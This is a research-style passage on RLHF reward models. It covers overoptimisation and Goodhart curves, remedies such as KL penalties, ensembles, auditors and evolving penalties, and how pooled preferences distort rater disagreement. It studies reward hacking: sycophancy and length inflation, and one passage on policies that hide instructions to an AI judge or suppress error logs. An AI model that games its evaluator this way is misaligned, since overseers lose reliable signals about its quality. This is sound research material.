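One cause is that ranking accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, however harmful they are. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm to training or even help it, and proposes versions of the accuracy score that account for this. These usually correlate better with the tuned policy's performance, although the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores match results from both best-of-$N$ and PPO much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do, but it tests the narrower task of fitting individual users' preferences.

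A better set of test responses can't fully solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues consider a developer who has corrected a reward model for one bias and wants to know whether the correction will work. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy, with the same test responses, reward model, correction and true reward. Every score computed on the test responses is therefore identical, but the results after training range from a clean success to a policy with lower true reward than before. The developer can tell these cases apart only by measuring the outputs of the tuned policy.

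### Why optimisation magnifies small errors

The exact solution to the RLHF objective has the reward inside an exponential. To see why, write the objective for a single prompt as

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and the sum runs over all responses. Since $r(y) = \beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm, and the whole expression becomes

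$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

with $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For any two responses it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

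An error in the gap between two scores is therefore divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated in the policy, so a smaller $\beta$ increases its effect.

Suppose 99% of the reference policy's outputs are sound, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. The other 1% are impressive but flawed, with a proxy reward of 4 and a true value of 0. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of a flawed output rise from 1:99 by a factor of $\exp(3)$, or about 20. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $\exp(6)$, or about 403.

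| KL penalty | Flawed outputs | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| β = 2 | 4% | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| β = 1 | 17% | 1.51 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.5 | 80% | 3.41 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.9% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who saw only the proxy reward would see steady improvement down the table. The size of the scoring error also matters a great deal. If the reward model scored the flawed outputs at 1.1 instead of 4, it would still rank them wrongly, and this would count as the same mistake on a benchmark that measures only rankings, but the flawed share at $\beta = 0.5$ would be only 1.2%.

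In this example the true value falls from the start, because nearly all the reference outputs are already sound. Real models also produce mediocre outputs, which optimisation can replace with sound ones. Suppose that 50% of the reference outputs are sound, 1% are flawed and 49% are mediocre, and that the mediocre ones have a proxy reward and a true value that are both 0. The average true value then rises from 0.50 to 0.61 at $\beta = 1.5$, but falls to 0.57 at $\beta = 1$ and to 0.11 at $\beta = 0.5$, where most outputs are flawed.

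Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general result that accounts for this rise and fall. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the change in its average after optimal training on the proxy is

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\Big(r^*(y),\ \frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}\Big)$$

The second quantity is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of each response. Training helps if, among the reference policy's outputs, the responses with large factors are also the truly better ones. As $\beta$ shrinks, the factor concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy rewards, so the outcome depends increasingly on the quality of those few responses, which a reward model can misjudge even if it is accurate on average.

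The formula describes a perfect optimiser, and practical algorithms fall short of it. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$N$ came close to the largest proxy gain possible for a given KL divergence, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. PPO and GRPO are therefore less efficient but not obviously safer, since a longer run can still reach responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

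### Overoptimisation curves

The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Using human raters at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

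They expressed the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-$N$ sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formulas

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2\log d)$$

where $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ are constants fitted to each reward model (the original writes them with α and β, which have nothing to do with the KL penalty). Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ and $d = \exp(a_2/b_2 - 1)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula with data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict results up to $N = 60{,}000$, and the prediction held. This is stronger evidence than a good fit after the fact.

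Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $b$, so optimisation could go further before the gold reward fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues used an existing classification of Goodhart effects to explain the curves. The mildest effect, regressional Goodhart, arises when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both have normal distributions, only a share

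$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of any gain in the proxy is real. With equal variances, half of the gain is an illusion, but the true reward never falls. The fall needs something worse. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the outputs into territory where the proxy no longer tracks quality. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature such as length goes along with quality without producing it. In adversarial Goodhart the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and they thought their models too weak for that. They warned that the curves might break down for models that can do it.

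*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

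Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If the true reward is normally distributed across responses with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ random responses scores about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A policy allowed a KL divergence of $K$ can do about as well as the best of $\exp(K)$ responses. But $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses. If each response suits the prompt with probability $p$, about $2pM$ of them do, and the policy can't reliably pick a better response than the best of these. The policy is therefore limited to the best of $n$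 responses, where $n$ is the smaller of $\exp(K)$ and $2pM$. The allowed KL divergence should thus grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and a larger divergence risks overoptimisation.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The best gain in gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly on either curve. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the data to about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the curve held that far. The tests used best-of-$N$ selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

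All of these experiments with gold models or AI judges leave out errors in the human labels. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. When people's judgments differ from what they want, optimisation can widen that gap too, and a curve measured against a gold model doesn't show it.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues try to give one explanation for all such failures. They write the true objective as $r^*(x,y) = f(z;x,y)$, where $z$ is the full set of things that matter about a response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator's score is $C(z;x,y)$, where $C$ compresses those things into one number. Very different responses can then get the same score, for instance a valid proof and a fabricated one that looks just as good. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. They add that policies and evaluators adapt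 to each other during training, which can entrench their shared blind spots. They rank the four kinds of reward hacking in their survey as levels, and expect policies to move up the levels as they become more capable. At the feature level, a policy exploits surface properties such as politeness or elaborate formatting. At the representation level, it might guess an answer and then write a chain of reasoning to justify it. At the evaluator level, it might hide instructions to an AI judge in its response, and at the environment level it might suppress an error log.

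The hypothesis is useful for sorting failures but harder to test. Nobody can measure $z$ or $C$ independently, so one can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the compression discarded the relevant feature. Compression also can't be the whole explanation, because the true objective $r^*$ in the hypothesis's own formulas is a single number too, and a policy couldn't exploit a single score that ranked every response correctly. The damage comes from wrong scores, and the definition of $C$ gives no way to predict which scores will be wrong.

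Some testable claims follow if one adds assumptions to this account. For a fixed amount of optimisation, an evaluator that scores more aspects of a response separately should be hacked less. More capable policies should exploit the same evaluator more. Gao and colleagues' results don't support the second claim. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from two small models, neither of which could do anything like rewriting its own tests.

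### Loss of variety

Optimisation can narrow the range of what a policy writes, even if each response is fine by itself. Researchers call this mode collapse. Suppose a reference policy uses two equally good story themes equally often, but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses that theme $\exp(5)$, or about 148, times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning can add to the effect. Wang and colleagues describe research in which rewarding successful samples lowered the probability of everything the policy hadn't sampled, including reasonable alternatives.

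Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw an extreme form of this when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model on creative writing and on clinical counselling. By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The repetition also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

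A reward model that scores each reply separately cannot penalise the habit of starting replies with "Okay", because a single reply that does so is fine. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on whole counselling conversations, so that the reward model scored each reply in the context of the earlier ones. The external measure of quality still rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing.

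### Wrong lessons from a correct reward

A policy can also learn the wrong behaviour when every reward in training is correct. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on questions with an attached document that always contains the true answer. Repeating what the document states and telling the user the truth then earn the same reward. If a user later attaches a document with an error, the assistant may repeat the error. The reward model might well have given that reply a low score, but it is not used after training. This failure is called policy misgeneralisation, and making the reward model more accurate on the training prompts would not prevent it.

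Adding prompts that separate the two lessons would help here, but only if the developers think of them. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues that points to the same difficulty in practice. A model could pass safety tests on prompts like those used in its safety training and still misbehave when it acted as an agent. In such cases, it is often hard to tell whether the reward was correct and the policy learned the wrong lesson, or whether the reward was itself flawed.

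### How well the remedies work

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds in general, a developer can use the penalty to stop near the peak, but must measure the true objective to find where the peak is.

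Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences on the same models. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B come from one experiment on sycophancy and another on length:

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 |
| PPO, no defence | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 |
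| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 |

The KL penalty removed about two-fifths of the sycophancy that PPO had added, but it lowered helpfulness by 9 points. The auditor in the last row is Beigi and colleagues' own method. They first train one model to exploit the reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the second model scales down the reward for suspicious responses. Among the models trained with RLHF, the one trained with the auditor did best on every measure here except helpfulness, where plain PPO was slightly ahead. These results may overstate the method's benefits, because Beigi and colleagues tested it themselves and trained the auditor on the kinds of exploit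 that the tests measured.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, and the table suggests that this helps somewhat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of reward models $n$ grows, provided the models' errors average out to zero. As with raters, averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested had one such error, a preference for confident wrong answers over hedged ones.

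#### Removing known biases

Fein and colleagues tried to remove individual biases from finished reward models. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations on, for example, long and short answers, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases for length, doubt and position, while average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at most. When they used the corrected models to choose among 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method didn't work well for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

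Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. The penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170 without changing accuracy on a multiple-choice test. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, though, and some of that loss may come directly from the push for shorter answers.

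Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction for length bias. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy has to choose between, all four recent reward models ended up penalising length, and in three of them this penalty was stronger than the original bias for or against length. Of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed, none reported enough to rule out that the correction had moved the bias elsewhere instead of removing it.

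#### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the tuned policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, which brings its training data back in line with what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a_2 - b_2\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a_2 - b_2\log d) + b_2\,d\log k$$

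The last term, the benefit of the fresh labels, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This result is derived rather than measured, and it assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances are additive. Wang and colleagues summarise later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

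The new data also need to cover exploits that the policy hasn't found yet. Baldo and colleagues used the policy's earlier outputs to build about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good counselling replies with replies showing known exploits, and added them to the original 30,000 training pairs. The retrained reward model was hardly more accurate on test pairs (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy found mostly different ways to exploit it. Beigi and colleagues' retrained model did reduce the behaviours they measured, but it had learned to penalise those behaviours. Baldo and colleagues collected no new human judgments, so their result doesn't show that fresh human labels would fail too.

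#### Evolving penalties

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, Dynalize, adjusts the reward as the policy changes during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then add one penalty, written in plain language, to a list. A smaller model checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the response's reward by 0.5 points. Dynalize removes penalties that the policy no longer triggers.

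| Task and training | Best quality score | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The scores come from external benchmarks, which Baldo and colleagues use as an estimate of true quality. Dynalize peaked higher in both tasks and declined less afterwards, even though the reward model gave its policies lower scores. An AI judge scores the counselling benchmark, and in the main results that judge was GLM 5.2, which had also proposed the penalties. This could have favoured Dynalize, but its advantage was about as large when Kimi K3 was the judge instead.

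Quality still fell slightly after its peak, and several of the most common habits persisted at low rates until training ended. The method can react only to habits that already appear in several responses. It also relies on a language model to recognise them, which adds computation for every response and gives the policy a second evaluator that it might learn to exploit.

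## What a single reward does to disagreement

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because people want different things from a chatbot. The agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected come from early RLHF projects. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives newer figures, based on the individual judgments behind two datasets whose makers had published only pooled labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave scores from 1 to 5 to the responses in about 12,000 pairs. Raters favoured opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

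Disagreement is more likely when more people judge a pair, so these figures don't mean that raters agree less than they used to. If each rater independently picks the more popular response 85% of the time, two raters agree on about 75% of pairs, but four raters are unanimous on only 52%.

### Mistakes, ambiguous prompts and differing values

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys disagreement in language data. It traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. In RLHF, the right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If a rater made a mistake, the developer should correct the label. If the prompt has two reasonable readings, the model could ask which one the user means. If raters have different tastes or values, there is no error to correct. A dataset that records only which response was preferred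 does not distinguish between these three cases.

Asking the same person twice, as in the retests described earlier, gives an estimate of random variation. Zhang and colleagues instead read disputed pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. They worked out the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
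|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One ambiguous prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited.

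Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. Their method can't fully establish this, because they inferred the raters' reasons from the responses being compared and agreed with each other only moderately (0.58 to 0.59 on the same kind of scale). Two responses may differ most visibly in length even if length didn't decide anyone's choice, and the same rater might choose differently on another day. Most of the causes they found have little to do with moral or political values.

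Another approach is to check whether ratings vary with who the rater is. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which gave 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this counts even "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement.

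The demographic differences are more informative, because random mistakes wouldn't produce them. With other characteristics held constant, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did. But agreement on toxicity within each of these groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, so a rater's gender, politics or ethnicity doesn't explain most of the disagreement. A developer who hired a demographically balanced group of raters would still have to decide how to handle their disagreements.

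### What people ask for

Comparisons show which response someone chose but not what they were looking for. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), one of the two datasets used in the consistency checks described earlier, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their backgrounds and stated preferences. The ratings come from 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, and the samples from the United Kingdom and the United States match the census.

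PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and no other value was requested in more than 23%. People who elaborated meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert sources, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular facts they suspected the model of withholding. A model could satisfy one of these groups and look evasive or biased to another.

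People wanted opposite things on some matters. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of these 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. About 11% mentioned content restrictions, which 65% of them favoured and 23% opposed. Many also attached conditions that a pairwise choice cannot record, such as that a model should not sound human unless the user asks.

These answers show what came to mind in a short survey, so participants who didn't mention a value may still care about it. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately (0.49). What people say they want may also differ from what they pick. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found factual claims in 12, nine of which contained errors. In two cases the user had picked the response with the most errors.

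### How training amplifies a majority

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response A to response B and that every rater is certain. As before, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a 60–40 split scores A above B by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. This reward model records the split accurately, but optimising against it distorts the split. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the best policy writes A $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so A makes up 98% of the outputs. The table gives A's share for other splits and penalties.

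| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% |

Whether this is a fault depends on why the 40% chose B. If they misread the responses, a policy that almost always writes A has filtered out noise, but if they want something different, it almost never gives them what they want. Casper and colleagues object that RLHF treats differences between raters as noise by default, so that the majority wins.

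Even before this step, many developers amplify the majority by replacing the raters' votes on each pair with a single majority label. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models trained on such data. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 scores, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed, 1.22 where they were divided, and 1.34 where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual judgment made the predicted gaps smaller, but the models still failed to tell divided pairs from agreed ones. Real reward models are therefore more decisive than even a perfect model of the kind in the table would be.

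Ali and colleagues compared how different ways of handling disagreement affect the tuned model. They used DPO to tune seven language models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the outputs. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings of each response lowered it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority voting, 0.146 with one rater per response, and 0.039 with only unanimous ratings.

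The unanimous set was small, since raters differed on 85% of cases, and this alone may explain its poor result. Data size is less likely to explain why averaging did better than using a single rater, because both methods leave one label per response. An average keeps some information about how strongly people felt, and that seems to have helped. But the experiment measured progress towards one fixed goal, lower toxicity, so it doesn't show that the models served a wider range of people.

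### When the vote and the average disagree

Counting votes also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the 60% prefer A by 1 unit and the 40% prefer B by 10 units. Switching from B to A then changes average welfare by

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

B is much better on average, but if everyone always picks their favourite, the fitted gap is the same 0.41 in favour of A. In the earlier example of responses worth 1 and 10, the reward model went wrong because raters overlooked the value of the better response. Here, every rater judges correctly, but the reward model's ranking is still wrong by the standard of average welfare.

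*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

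The students' income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity and the instructions they were following are usually hidden context too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden instructions using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of jailbreaks, the model trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. The combined model was also slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness than the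 model trained only on helpfulness (68.2% against 72.6%), so it served neither group's goal as well as that group's own model did.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out exactly which compromise the pooled reward reaches. The Borda count is an old voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. For responses, it is the average probability of winning a comparison:

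$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

where $m$ is the number of responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. They prove that the fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

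A Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both rivals by 60% to 40%, and B beats C unanimously. The Borda counts are

$$\text{BC}(A) = \tfrac{0.6+0.6}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \text{BC}(B) = \tfrac{0.4+1}{2} = 0.7, \qquad \text{BC}(C) = \tfrac{0.4+0}{2} = 0.2$$

B gets the highest fitted reward, about 0.31 above A, even though most raters prefer A to B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, B makes up about 95% of the outputs. If the developers had never collected comparisons with C, A would have made up 98%. Including a response that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two the policy mostly produces.

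B is arguably the better compromise here, since everyone ranks it first or second. But developers rarely choose the alternatives in the data with this effect in mind. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a partial fix, a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss that prevents near-copies of a response from skewing the result.

A response's Borda count can also be read as its average percentile in the raters' individual rankings of all the alternatives. This explains the Pell Grant case, because information that could decide whether a student can afford college can't count for more than first place in that student's ranking, however much it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this limit on intensity can also be useful, since a rule that followed the strongest preferences could hand control to extremists. The limit doesn't remove every incentive to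 exaggerate, because raters can sometimes gain under a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem.

If the variation caused by hidden context is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility under mild conditions. That assumption may fit raters who are a bit noisy, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant case, where one response matters far more to some people than to others.

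### What comparisons cannot reveal

Such data don't contain enough information to recover average welfare, whatever the algorithm. In the population above, 60% prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10. Suppose that in a second population, 60% prefer A by 10 and 40% prefer B by 1. If everyone picks their favourite, both populations produce the same comparisons, but average welfare favours B by 3.4 units in the first and A by 5.6 in the second. Whichever option a method picks from these comparisons, it is wrong for one of the populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

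Pairwise choices can also fail to show that distinct groups exist. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all raters chose at random. A Bradley–Terry model gives the three responses equal rewards in both cases, so it can't distinguish two opposed groups from raters with no preferences. Casper and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that binary preferences can't identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context.

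Knowing which answers came from the same person would help in this example. In the divided population, anyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, while in the random one the two choices are independent. Datasets that discard rater identities lose this evidence. Rater identities would show a developer that there are two camps, but not how much each camp cares.

### How much welfare the pooled reward can lose

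The problem is less severe when raters sometimes choose against their own preferences. In the earlier example, 60% prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10. If each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, those with the weak preference pick A only 73% of the time, while those with the strong preference almost always pick B. A then wins just 44% of comparisons, so the majority choice is B, which also has higher average welfare. People choose against weak preferences more often than strong ones, so the noise in their choices carries some information about preference strength.

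Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far this helps. Their measure, distortion, comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda(u(x)-u(y)))$. A larger $\lambda$ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. (The original calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

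$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+\exp(-\lambda)}{1-\exp(-\lambda)}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the bound is 1.08. At $\lambda = 5$, where a user picks the better of two responses about 73% of the time when it is better by 0.2, the bound is 2.5. This means that in the worst case, whatever the algorithm, users could have been two and a half times as well off on average.

RLHF's distortion is higher than this minimum. When $\lambda$ is large and KL divergence is not limited, it is at least about $\lambda$, twice the unavoidable amount. With a limit on KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\lambda$, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and it achieves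 the minimum in all these settings.

These are worst cases, found by searching over all possible populations, so we can infer little from them about the loss on a typical prompt. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a rough idea of a milder case, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best single choice for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Choosing a coffee is very different from giving political advice, but the example suggests that the loss can be noticeable without being catastrophic.

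### Failing simple tests of fairness

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule ought to meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater ranks one response above another, the reward model does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model produces that ranking. In the example of A, B and C, the majority ranking is A, B, C, so the Borda result violates majority consistency. It can't violate Pareto optimality, because a response that every rater ranks above another always has the higher Borda count.

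Even that guarantee no longer holds when the reward model can't score each response independently. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, where the reward is a weighted sum of a response's fixed features. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model, or minimising a wide range of similar losses, can then violate both axioms. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the weights that best fit the data overall can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one everybody agrees on.

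Real reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of internal features, but training adjusts the features as well as the weights. The proof therefore shows that such failures are possible but does not establish how common they are. Ge and colleagues also construct a linear rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates them less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

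People often cite Arrow's impossibility theorem in this context, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of attractive conditions at once. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) warns that the theorem doesn't transfer directly, because it concerns rankings of discrete options while RLHF optimises continuous rewards. She still draws the broader lesson that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

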